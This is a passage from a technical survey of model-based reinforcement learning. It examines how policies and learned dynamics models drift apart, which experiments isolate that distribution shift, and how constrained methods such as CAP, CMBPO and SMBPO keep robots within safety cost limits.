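| Small change, using all past data | Best policy for the current model, before the model changes (model as leader) | Stable, slightly slower |

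Changing the policy and the model drastically at the same time fails because the new model is fitted to the old policy's states, while the new policy exploits the old model's errors, so neither is suited to the other. In the stable schemes, one adapts fully while the other changes slowly enough for that adaptation to remain useful.

Ross and Bagnell's method is a model-as-leader method, and trust-region methods resemble policy-as-leader ones. MBPO falls between the two, because it refits its model on all past data but changes its policy in many small steps. On standard locomotion tasks, Rajeswaran and colleagues report that their policy-as-leader method needed about half as much real data as MBPO and worked with rollouts of hundreds of steps. Long rollouts may therefore be less risky when the policy stays close to the data its model has just fitted.

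### When old data is wrong

The two stable schemes, policy-as-leader and model-as-leader, have different weaknesses. Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the length of a robot's forearm partway through training on a reaching task. The policy-as-leader method recovered faster because it fits its model to recent data and so discards transitions collected with the old arm. When they moved the targets instead, the model-as-leader method recovered faster because its model was accurate over a wider area.

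*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) applies the same idea to a world model that works with compressed representations. When an online test detects an abrupt rise in the model's prediction loss, the algorithm discards old transitions but keeps the learned representation. After gravity changed or the robot's actuators wore, this led to faster recovery than continuing to train on the whole buffer or starting with a fresh dynamics model. The benefit appeared only when the change was severe enough to make the old data obsolete. The tests used three random seeds for each kind of change.

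Those changes come from outside and make the old transitions false. In closed-loop distribution shift, the old transitions are still true but describe states the policy no longer visits. Deleting them can improve the model's fit elsewhere, but it also discards correct information that the policy will need if it returns to those states.

### Limiting how far each side moves

A more direct way to keep the policy and model matched is to restrict one update. *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) subtracts an allowance for model error from the predicted return to get a lower bound on the real return, then chooses the model and policy together to maximise that bound. If every optimisation succeeds, real performance cannot fall from one round to the next. Janner and colleagues note that the method keeps the policy near a reference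 policy, so the guarantee limits how much the policy can change in each round.

Other methods limit how much the model changes, because a policy tuned to one model can suddenly perform badly in the next. *How to Fine-tune the Model* (2023) criticises an earlier method that set this limit with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is too low, the model cannot change enough to correct its errors, and the next round starts with a badly biased model. The paper's own method, USB-PO, adjusts the size of each update by weighing the change in the model against its remaining error.

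Restricting the rollouts does not constrain either the policy update or the model update. MBPO uses the same rollout length $k$ everywhere, whether a rollout starts in a well-covered state or a rare one. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) instead ends each rollout when it leaves the region where the model's uncertainty is acceptable. Its guarantee covers only that region, so a larger region allows longer rollouts but weakens the bound. As in MOReL, this works only if the uncertainty estimate rises where the model is wrong. MOReL penalizes the policy for reaching an uncertain state, whereas stopping a rollout only withholds training data from beyond that state.

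### When to refit

Infrequent refitting leaves the policy training on an outdated model, while refitting too often can overfit the model to a small buffer. Too many policy updates between refits let the policy exploit the model's errors, and too few make poor use of the model. Lai and colleagues trained a second reinforcement learning agent, AutoMBPO, to make these choices. At intervals it decides whether to refit the model, and it can raise or lower the number of policy updates, the rollout length and the share of real data.

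AutoMBPO beat MBPO's original settings on all six tasks. It refitted the model more often on complex tasks, such as Ant and Humanoid. On Hopper, it reduced the number of policy updates once the policy had nearly converged. Adjusting only the number of policy updates helped on Hopper but not on Ant, while adjusting only how often the model was refitted helped on Ant but not on Hopper.

The share of real data changed more consistently, rising during training on every task. Adjusting only this share kept much of the benefit on nearly all of them. Lai and colleagues had predicted this rise from a bound with two competing terms. Early on, real data is scarce, and generated data helps the policy avoid overfitting. As real data accumulates, that advantage shrinks but the model's errors remain. Their analysis assumes model errors follow one fixed distribution in every state, so it leaves out closed-loop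 shift, which would make the errors larger in states the policy has just begun to visit.

AutoMBPO learned its schedule by training MBPO from scratch many times. This is feasible in a simulator, but on a real robot it would use far more real data than MBPO saves. A more practical lesson from the experiment is to use a fixed schedule that raises the share of real data over time. A safety limit would further complicate the timing, because the estimate checked against the limit also changes with each refit.

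### When the planner outruns the value estimates

The loop can fail even when the model is accurate. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines systems such as TD-MPC2, which choose actions by searching through rollouts in a world model. Searching takes a lot of compute, so these systems train their value function on actions from a policy network, which takes less compute to run. The planner then uses this value function to evaluate actions that the policy network would rarely take.

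As with untried actions in offline reinforcement learning, the value estimates are often too high, and training can spread the error to other states. If $\pi$ is the planner's policy and $\beta$ the one behind the value function's training data, a single value update under $\pi$ can differ from the same update under $\beta$ by up to

$$\gamma\,\|\hat Q\|_\infty\sqrt{2\,D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)}$$

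With $\gamma = 0.99$, values up to 100 and a largest KL divergence of 0.01, this is 14. Unlike an offline method, the system keeps collecting data, which can correct an inflated value, but only if the planner's actions are executed on the real system and training uses the results before the planner switches to other actions.

Cheng and colleagues replace the separate planner and policy network with one diffusion policy. It refines random action sequences towards those with high predicted return, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the behaviour in the buffer. In tests on 121 tasks from four benchmarks, it matched or exceeded competing methods. On eight tasks where they tracked the actions during training, the diffusion policy's actions stayed much closer to the policy network's than TD-MPC2's did.

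## Experiments that separate distribution shift from other causes

When a policy trained in a learned model does badly in the real system, the cause may be closed-loop distribution shift, but the model may also be inaccurate even on its own training data, or the value estimates may be wrong although the model is right. Watching a failed run rarely reveals which, because a failing policy reaches unusual states whatever made it fail. Several researchers have therefore changed one part of the training loop at a time. They gave the policy a perfect model, trained the model on another policy's data, or stopped updating the model while the policy improved.

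### MBPO on a second benchmark

MBPO, which adds model-generated transitions to SAC, became known for its results on OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, compared MBPO with SAC on six Gym tasks and on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine and has several similar robots. They ran each task with six random seeds and limited the model's rollouts to one step, so prediction errors could not accumulate across steps.

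On Gym, MBPO matched or beat SAC. On the Control Suite, with the same settings, it learned no faster than SAC on any task, and on several it never improved on a random policy. The number of such tasks is six out of 15 in the paper's text but seven in the same researchers' follow-up study.

MBPO without its generated transitions is SAC, so those transitions are the obvious cause to suspect. The comparison is less clear than it could be, because the paper's text gives SAC one policy update per real step and MBPO 20, whereas its list of settings gives both 20. But a separate test also suggests that the generated transitions are the cause. It varied the share of generated data in each training batch from zero towards MBPO's usual 95%. On hopper-stand and humanoid-stand, two tasks in which a simulated robot has to stand, returns fell as the share rose, and on humanoid-stand even a little generated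 data reduced them severely.

The model was also much less accurate on the tasks where MBPO failed. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured its error as

$$\frac{\|\hat y - y\|_2}{\|y\|_2} \times 100\%$$

where $y$ is the true next observation and reward, and $\hat y$ is the prediction. The error settled well below 25% on all six Gym tasks. On the failed Control Suite tasks it settled above 25%, and on the Hopper tasks above 100%. A model that always predicted zero would score exactly 100%, so the Hopper models were worse than useless by this measure.

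These figures come from the replay buffer, the model's own training data, because measuring error on fresh rollouts would have taken too much computation. They therefore leave out any extra error in states the policy has only just begun to visit, but they show that the model was inaccurate even on the data it was trained on.

### Replacing the model with the real simulator

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then let MBPO generate its extra transitions in the real simulator, starting from states in the buffer. This removes all model error, whether from closed-loop shift or bad fitting. On six Control Suite tasks, MBPO improved its policy even where it had previously failed completely, but on four of the six it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC.

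Model error therefore explains the complete failures, but not all of MBPO's shortfall. The test removes all model error, so it can't show how much of that error came from distribution shift.

The researchers also checked whether long training had left the networks less able to learn. Periodically resetting the dynamics model made no difference. Resetting the policy and value networks helped, and MBPO then performed well above ordinary SAC on both tasks with a four-legged robot. But the same resets also improved SAC, which still outperformed MBPO on most tasks. Tuning MBPO across 441 runs with 174 combinations of settings produced no consistent success on the two standing tasks.

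### Removing the feedback with a fixed buffer

In ordinary training, the model and the policy affect each other, so once both are bad it is hard to tell where the trouble began. In their follow-up, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, broke the loop as follows:

1. They trained three SAC agents on humanoid-stand and three on Gym's Walker2d, where MBPO works.
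2. For each task, they kept the replay buffer of the agent with the most consistently high returns.
3. They revealed its transitions gradually to MBPO's dynamics model, to imitate the way data arrives during training.

The model's predictions no longer affected the next batch of data, but the problem remained. The model still predicted rewards close to zero, even though the humanoid buffer contained rewards well above zero. This suggests that MBPO's policy did not cause the problem by collecting poor data.

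The researchers traced this to the training targets. MBPO's model predicts the change in state and the reward as one list of numbers, trained with a single loss. Rewards in the Control Suite lie between 0 and 1, but some state changes may be far larger. Under a squared-error loss, for example, a 10% error on a velocity change of 50 adds 25 to the loss, while predicting 0 for a reward of 1 adds only 1. Training then does little to correct the reward prediction. MBPO's actual loss also involves predicted variances, but the mismatched scales had a similar effect.

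Bad reward predictions greatly distort value estimates when 95% of the training data is generated. If every real reward were 1 and every generated reward were 0, the average reward in a batch would be 0.05. At $\gamma = 0.99$, value estimates would settle near 5 instead of 100. In the original experiments, some estimates were far worse, around $-10^8$.

Putting all the targets on a common scale corrected the reward predictions, and MBPO began to improve its policy on humanoid-stand, though it still performed worse than SAC. The other problem was that the model predicted the difference between successive states. This is standard practice because most things change little in one step, but on humanoid-stand it led to high predicted variance, which made the generated transitions unreliable. Predicting the next state directly reduced the variance.

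Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then tried the repairs in normal closed-loop training on all seven failed tasks. Either repair alone left returns low. With both, MBPO beat SAC on five of the tasks, three with a humanoid and two with a four-legged robot, and kept its good results on Gym. Neither repair limits how far the policy moves, refits the model more often or favours recent data, so closed-loop shift was probably not the main cause of failure on those five tasks.

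The two Hopper tasks remained unsolved. The researchers suspected a contact sensor whose reading jumps abruptly, which a model that predicts a single Gaussian handles badly. Without the sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop. The sensor can't be the whole explanation, because MBPO had also done worse than SAC on Hopper when its model was the real simulator, which reproduces the sensor exactly.

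Filtering out uncertain predictions, a common defence against unfamiliar states, did not solve the problem. The researchers tested two variants of MBPO on humanoid-stand. M2AC keeps the least uncertain half of the generated transitions and lowers their rewards according to the remaining uncertainty. MACURA, the method from *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, rejects any transition above an uncertainty threshold. Both failed with the original model and recovered once the model had the two repairs. The filters may have failed because they measure disagreement between networks, and networks with the same badly scaled targets can predict the same wrong reward. The researchers did not tune either method thoroughly, so better settings might have improved the results.

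The fixed buffer shows that the fault can arise without feedback, but it doesn't measure how much feedback worsens it. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil think low value estimates also reduced exploration, which made the real data less varied and stalled the policy further. So the feedback loop may have amplified a fault that began in the model's training targets.

### Wrong values in a perfect model

Offline methods such as MOPO penalise uncertain predictions on the theory that model error is the problem. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this theory by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. With no uncertainty left, every penalty is zero, so these methods reduce to the same algorithm. If model error were the only problem, that algorithm should do at least as well as the methods did with the learned model.

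The table gives normalised scores, where 100 is roughly expert performance. MOBILE was the strongest existing method that penalises uncertainty. RAVL, the researchers' own method, trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate.

| Robot and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
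| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Performance collapsed on Walker2d and most Hopper datasets but fell much less on HalfCheetah, so the paper's claim that existing methods "completely fail" with perfect dynamics is too strong there.

Sims and colleagues blame the short rollouts, which start in recorded states and stop after $k$ steps, as in MBPO. Some states are reachable on the last step but no earlier. If $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ of a rollout, $s$ is an edge-of-reach state when

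$$\rho_{k,\pi}(s) > 0 \text{ for some } \pi, \qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s) = 0 \text{ for every } \pi \text{ and } t = 1,\dots,k-1$$

The rollout always stops there, so the policy never takes an action from such a state. Training uses the state's value as a target for the previous step but never corrects that value.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step it can stay put or move one position either way. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays at position 0, and nothing otherwise. The recorded states are positions 0 and 1, rollouts last two steps, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The robot can reach position 2 after one step but position 3 only after two, so position 3 is an edge-of-reach state.

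Staying at position 0 forever is worth 10, and position 3 is worth $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.3$ because the robot has to walk back to position 0. Suppose the value network's initial estimate for position 3 is 20.

| Position | True value | Value after training with two-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 9 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 18 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 20 (never corrected) |

Each value in the last column is 0.9 times the one below it. The policy now leaves the only reward in the corridor and walks to position 3, although the dynamics are exactly right. With a neural network, the error can also grow, because raising the value of position 2 may raise the estimate for its neighbour, position 3. Three-step rollouts would correct position 3 but make position 4 the new edge.

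A larger version of this example gave Sims and colleagues their most direct evidence. They simulated a point moving on a plane, using 10-step rollouts instead of 30-step episodes. The policy improved at first, then began heading for states it had not tried, and eventually ignored the reward. When they inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states and changed nothing else, training succeeded. These corrections affected only 0.4% of the states sampled during training.

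Learned models also provide evidence. When Sims and colleagues removed the uncertainty penalties on Walker2d, value estimates exploded. Predicted rewards would have had to reach about $10^8$ to explain this, but the rewards the policy collected in the model stayed below 10 and did not exceed the true ones. The researchers argue that the penalties help mainly by accident, because uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. They acknowledge that models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate, so model error may matter more elsewhere.

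Whether this counts as closed-loop distribution shift depends on which component's training data one considers. With the true dynamics, the model is correct in every state. But the value network has no data on actions from edge-of-reach states, and its errors lead the policy towards those states. The experiment shows that correcting the dynamics model is not enough when the value estimates still lack coverage.

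### Refitting a robot's world model

Robotics researchers have begun to train policies inside world models that generate video. The policies are often vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Comparing training in a frozen world model with training in a refitted one seems a natural way to test for closed-loop shift.

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fit a world model to 1,500 rollouts of the starting policy and trained the policy inside it. Partway through training, they collected 1,000 rollouts from the improved policy and refit the model once. They compared this with world models fit only to the starting policy's rollouts, on two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks called Spatial and Object. The table gives success rates as percentages.

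| Data for the world model | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 63.6 | 36.4 | 50.0 |
| 1,500 rollouts of the starting policy | 75.4 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| 2,500 rollouts of the starting policy | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| 1,500 of the starting policy and 1,000 of the improved policy | 84.2 | 80.8 | 82.5 |

The row with 2,500 rollouts makes this a much better experiment than a plain comparison of frozen and refitted models, which would show only that refitting adds 6.7 points. A thousand extra rollouts of the starting policy add 1.7 points, so the other 5.0 come from collecting those rollouts with the improved policy instead. Still, most of the total improvement, 25.8 of 32.5 points, came from a world model trained without data from the improved policy. Shift appears to have limited later progress on these tasks, but it did not prevent learning.

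Even the 5.0 points may not all come from shift. The starting policy completed only 36% of its attempts on the Object tasks. The improved policy succeeds more often, so its rollouts contain more successes, which might help a world model whichever policy produced them. Refitting also gives the policy a new world model partway through training, which may stop it from exploiting errors in the old one. Jiang and colleagues report these results without error bars, so it is hard to judge how much they would vary between runs.

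In the training curves, the policy's success rate kept rising inside the first world model but lagged behind in the real environment. After the refit, the two rates agreed better. Distribution shift would produce this pattern, but so would a policy that gradually learned to exploit errors present in the model from the beginning.

WoVR also starts some rollouts shortly before the point where the policy usually fails, so that the world model has fewer steps to accumulate errors. Removing this feature lowered the average success rate from 82.5% to 79.7%. Accumulated errors therefore seem to matter in addition to the source of the data.

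On a real Franka robot arm, WoVR raised average success over three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0%. These tests don't measure the effect of refitting the world model, because Jiang and colleagues omitted that step to save effort. Instead, they fitted the model to rollouts from several stages of the policy's imitation training.

### Refitting while a real robot learns

In *Rollback*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) refit the world model while training a policy on a real robot. Their algorithm goes back to decision points in the robot's attempts, tries other actions in the world model and trains the policy on which ones worked better. The robot keeps running the latest policy, and the algorithm repeatedly updates the world model with the new trajectories. For comparison, the researchers also trained policies with a world model frozen after its initial training.

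| Task | Frozen world model | Refitted world model |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling blocks from a Jenga tower | 64.67% (97 of 150 trials) | 69.33% (104 of 150) |
| Tossing a ball into a bucket | 26.67% (24 of 90 trials) | 40.00% (36 of 90) |

On ball tossing, the starting policy succeeded in 23 of 90 trials (25.56%). After eight hours of training, it succeeded in 24 with the frozen world model and 36 with the refitted one. If the trials are independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The gap of seven successes on the Jenga task could easily be chance. Refitting also raised the average number of blocks the robot removed in a row from 1.90 to 2.60, which suggests that it may matter more over long sequences.

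Unlike the WoVR experiment, this comparison does not hold the amount of data constant. Both policies can learn directly from the robot's new trajectories, but of the two world models, only the refitted one trains on them. Its advantage could come from more data, more training or a better match with the current policy. WoVR's results suggest that more data of the old kind would have helped only a little, but WoVR is a different system and its tasks were simulated.

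Rollback normally scores an action by averaging the outcomes of several imagined continuations. In another comparison on the Jenga task, Luo and colleagues used single outcomes instead, and success fell to 59.33% even though they still refitted the world model. The noisier training labels from single outcomes thus seem to have done at least as much harm as freezing the world model.

To check the world model directly, the researchers fed it the recorded actions from 64 real episodes of a tabletop curling game and compared the predicted video with the recordings. The average pixel error was 19.52 for the frozen model and 12.96 for the refitted one. The gap widened in the last quarter of each episode, where the errors averaged 23.73 and 14.47. In one case, the frozen model moved a stone that had actually stopped at the centre of the target, which would have changed the score and therefore the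 label on that action.

The refitted model had trained on those 64 episodes, so its lower error partly reflects fit to its training data. The frozen model's error is more informative because the episodes were new to it. But attributing that error to shift also requires measuring the frozen model's error on unseen episodes from the kind of data it was trained on. If that error were just as high, the model would be inaccurate even without shift.

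### What each design can establish

| Design | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use the true simulator as the model | Does removing all model error cure the failure? | How much of that error came from shift? |
| Train the model on a fixed buffer of good data | Does the model go wrong without feedback from the policy? | How much worse does feedback make it? |
| Insert correct values at edge-of-reach states | Do uncorrected values cause the collapse? | Do they matter as much when the model is less accurate? |
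| Freeze or refit the world model | Does updating the model help? | Is the benefit from more data or from different states? |
| Refit with equal amounts of old-policy and new-policy data | Does it matter which policy collected the data? | Is the benefit from familiar states or from more successes? |

A cleaner experiment would combine several of these designs. It would first test one frozen model on unseen data from the old and new policies to measure how much its error rises when the policy changes. It would then refit three copies of the model, each on the same amount of data from a different policy: the old one, the new one, and a third that succeeds as often as the new one but visits other states. If only the new policy's data helped, the likely reason would be that it covers the states the new policy visits.

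Such an experiment should also count safety violations. These studies measure policies by reward or task success, but a shift that barely changes either can still make a policy violate a tight safety limit.

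## Meeting cost limits while model and policy are still changing

A constrained learner that trains in a dynamics model checks predicted cost against its limit, but the limit applies to real cost. Predicted and real cost are most likely to differ in states that became common only after the latest policy update. A policy can therefore meet its limit in the model and exceed it in reality, and often the first data to reveal the error is collected during the violation.

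### One turn of the loop

Suppose a warehouse robot may spend an average of at most 10 steps per trip within half a metre of a shelf.

1. The current policy drives slowly and spends 6 steps per trip too close to a shelf. A model fitted to those trips also predicts 6.
2. The policy trains in the model, where faster cornering earns more reward. Every corner in the data was slow, so the model predicts that the robot will hold its line at speed. The predicted cost rises to 9, which is within the limit.
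3. The new policy runs. At the higher speed the wheels slip, the robot swings wide, and the real cost is 25.
4. These trips join the data. The refitted model predicts the slipping, and the next update slows the robot down.

No earlier policy drove fast enough to slip, so the only data that could correct the model came from trips that broke the cost limit. The next policy may exploit another underestimate, and the cycle repeats. Even a small underestimate is enough to break the limit, because high-reward policies usually have costs right at it.

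A learner that avoids danger also collects few examples of it. In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) learn both the dynamics and the cost function from data. They point out that a classifier can be very accurate while labelling every state safe, because so few states are unsafe. Their method stores safe and unsafe examples separately and caps the ratio between them.

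### Violations during training and afterwards

A cost limit on the final policy, $\pi_N$, requires only that $J_C(\pi_N) \le b$. Safe exploration requires $J_C(\pi_n) \le b$ for every policy $\pi_n$ that runs on the real system during learning. A method can therefore meet the limit with its final policy after exceeding it with earlier ones.

In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) ran the plain loop, which makes no allowance for model error, on 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares. It finished with an average cost of 0.097, just within the limit of 0.1, but on average about 10 of the 30 policies it used during training broke the limit.

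An agent can also avoid violations during training and then commit them after deployment. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) build a simulator of a car-racing game from old recordings. People drive in it and judge the results, and those judgements train a reward model. Training causes no new real violations because nothing runs in the real environment. However, Kazantzidis and colleagues note that the agent can still enter unsafe states once deployed if the reward model misses a safety requirement. To reduce that risk, they also ask people for the safety reasons behind their judgements.

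### Adding uncertainty to the predicted cost

Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), the method of Ma and colleagues, tightens the limit inside the model $\hat P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \kappa\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right] \le b$$

Here $u$ measures the model's uncertainty and $\kappa$ sets its weight. The proof shows that real cost exceeds predicted cost by at most a constant times the model error along the policy's path *in the model*. If the penalty covers that error in every state and action, any policy that meets the tightened limit also meets the real one. This bound does not include Ross and Bagnell's density ratio, but the guarantee requires $u$ to be accurate even in states with no data.

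With finitely many states, visit counts $n(s,a)$ can provide such a penalty. For $K$ training rounds and confidence $1-\delta$, Ma and colleagues use

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4K|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. In the gridworlds, spreading all 15,000 training samples evenly would give each of the 256 state-action pairs about 59 visits. At 95% confidence, $u$ would still be about 1.35, although the error it bounds, a total variation distance, cannot exceed 1. Ma and colleagues accept that this penalty can rule out every policy. In practice they use $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ and adjust $\kappa$ after each episode:

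$$\kappa_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \kappa_t + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_t) - b)\big)$$

Suppose the limit is 10, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1$. An episode with a real cost of 14 raises $\kappa$ to $1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.4$. If the next episode costs 7, $\kappa$ falls to $1.4 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.1$. A plan with a predicted cost of 8 and a total uncertainty of 1.6 has a penalised cost of 9.6 at first, 10.24 after the first episode and 9.76 after the second, so the algorithm allows the plan, rejects it and then allows it again.

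A positive $\kappa$ can stop changing only when real costs equal the limit on average, so the rule moves costs towards the limit instead of keeping them a margin below it. It also responds only after an episode with high costs.

In the gridworlds, CAP recorded no violations and earned almost as much reward as the plain loop. This result supports the adaptive penalty but not the theorem, because the experiment did not use the theorem's penalty. The appendix suggests that CAP's first policy may have broken the limit, which is hard to reconcile with the count of zero violations.

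For robots, CAP plans by sampling action sequences and predicting their outcomes with an ensemble of networks. The penalty $u$ is the largest spread that any network predicts for the next state. The table shows results for HalfCheetah with a limit of 152 on a cost that measures speed. The first three methods use no dynamics model, and two of them, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, are designed to keep the cost within the limit.

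| Method | Training episodes | Episodes over the limit | Cost at the end | Return at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1,000 | 378 | 296.9 | 2,791 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 108 | 150.7 | 1,437 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000 | 203 | 160.2 | 1,591 |
| CAP with κ fixed at 0 | 100 | 80 | 198.1 | 1,588 |
| CAP with κ fixed at 1 | 100 | 0 | 111.5 | 1,093 |
| CAP with κ fixed at 10 | 100 | 0 | 5.4 | −37 |
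| CAP with adaptive κ | 100 | 1.7 | 144.3 | 1,456 |

PPO-Lagrangian broke the cost limit in 108 episodes before ending within it. With $\kappa = 10$, the robot was safe because it never learned to run. A fixed $\kappa$ of 1 also caused no violations, while adaptive CAP, which started at 1 too, had a few violations but a third more reward.

CAP did less well on Car-Racing, where the policy sees images and the car must never skid. The car skidded in 93 of about 200 training episodes, compared with 184 without the penalty. At the end of training, it still averaged 0.4 skidding steps per episode.

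### Cutting rollouts short when the networks disagree

Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, run Constrained Policy Optimization largely on model-generated data. Their method, CMBPO, starts from the old policy's cost and uses the model to predict the change. The true cost of the new policy exceeds this estimate by at most

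$$\frac{4\,\delta_C}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(\epsilon_\pi^2 + 2\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m\big)\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest change of policy in any state, $\epsilon_m$ is the largest model error, and $\delta_C$ is the largest one-step inconsistency in the model's cost values. Every term contains $\epsilon_\pi$, so model error cannot cause any excess if the policy stays the same. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and both errors at 0.01, the excess is at most about $12\,\delta_C$.

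Nobody can measure $\epsilon_m$ in unvisited states, so Zanger and colleagues substitute the average disagreement between $M$ networks with predictions $P_1,\dots,P_M$:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m}\sum_{n} D_{KL}\big(P_m(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,P_n(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

A rollout ends before its accumulated disagreement passes a limit. For one state variable and two networks with the same predicted spread, $D$ is 0.5 if their predictions differ by one standard deviation and 4.5 if they differ by three. With a limit of 5, a rollout could last ten steps in the first case but only one in the second. The algorithm sets the limit from the disagreement it measures on data from an untrained policy.

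A second limit applies to the average disagreement over the training data. If the generated data has twice the permitted average, at least half of the training data must be real.

Zanger and colleagues tested a four-legged robot near walls it could knock over, HalfCheetah behind a moving obstacle, and the four-legged robot in the circle task. The table gives the total cost, in thousands, that each method incurred before its policy met the cost limit and earned a set return.

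| Task | CMBPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntSafe (walls) | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| HalfCheetahSafe (obstacle) | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
| AntCircle | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

CMBPO's total was lower because it needed far fewer real steps. Its final policies met the limit, but during training CMBPO stayed within it slightly less consistently than the other constrained methods, which Zanger and colleagues attribute to poor value estimates early on. An operator who wants to minimize total damage would prefer CMBPO, but one who must comply in every episode might not.

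Adaptive rollout lengths clearly helped, but it was uncertain whether adjusting the share of real data did. The comparison used four random seeds for CMBPO and two for the other methods. CMBPO performed poorly in preliminary tests on the Safety Gym benchmark.

### Penalising states that lead to a crash

If a car is travelling too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian, no action can prevent the collision, even though it hasn't happened yet. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call such a state irrecoverable in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. In their method, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), the engineer lists the violations, and the algorithm uses the model to find the irrecoverable states. They assume that a violation follows within $H^*$ steps of entering an irrecoverable state.

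In training, an unsafe state becomes a trap that costs $C$ on every later step. A policy that enters an irrecoverable state can earn at most $r_{\max}$ per step for $H^*$ steps before it falls into the trap. A policy that stays safe earns at least $r_{\min}$ per step forever. Staying safe is therefore always worth more if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ must exceed 0.11 if violations follow within 10 steps, 0.83 for 60 steps and 151 for 500. A car that makes twenty decisions a second and takes three seconds to stop needs the 60-step value. Model rollouts for the car should ideally also be at least 60 steps long, but longer rollouts give model errors more time to build up.

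The guarantee requires a calibrated model, one that predicts a set of next states that always includes the true one. The policy then plans for the worst state in that set. In practice, SMBPO averages over its networks because planning for the worst case hampered exploration, so the guarantee does not cover the algorithm as implemented.

The experiments penalised falls by Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, and contact between HalfCheetah's head and the ground. Over five seeds, SMBPO matched or exceeded the returns of four model-free safety methods with far fewer violations. It also had fewer violations than ordinary MBPO. Raising $C$ reduced violations further but slowed learning. Thomas and colleagues plot return against total violations during training, so these results don't show how often the final policy fails.

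An engineer can easily define a fall for a simulated robot but would struggle to list unsafe camera images. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies in a video world model and learns the safety signal from data instead.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

All three methods need a warning wherever the model might be dangerously wrong. Suppose every network in the warehouse robot's ensemble was trained only on slow corners and extrapolates the same smooth turn to higher speeds. The networks agree, and each predicts a small spread, so CAP adds almost no penalty. Raising $\kappa$ would barely help, because it multiplies a number near zero. CMBPO lets the rollout continue, and SMBPO has no predicted crash to penalise, even if it plans for the worst prediction in its ensemble.

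This risk is realistic under closed-loop shift because the networks share their training data and usually their design. The uncertainty filters that failed on humanoid-stand in Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's experiments are an example.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, argue that earlier methods ignored model uncertainty or handled it only indirectly. Their method learns a distribution over the worst future violation and requires a chosen quantile of it to be safe. In training, a backup policy replaces any action that fails this test. In evaluation, the algorithm looks for a compromise between the proposed action and the backup action, so the violation counts from training and evaluation come from different controllers. The learned distribution depends on the ensemble's predictions, so it can miss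 an error that all the networks share.

### Keeping every training policy within the limit

Newer methods start from a policy that is already safe. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, take a cautious policy $\hat\pi$ from a simulator or old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, estimates its future cost with an added penalty for uncertainty $\sigma_n$:

$$Q_C(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\;\Big|\; s_0=s,\, a_0=a\right]$$

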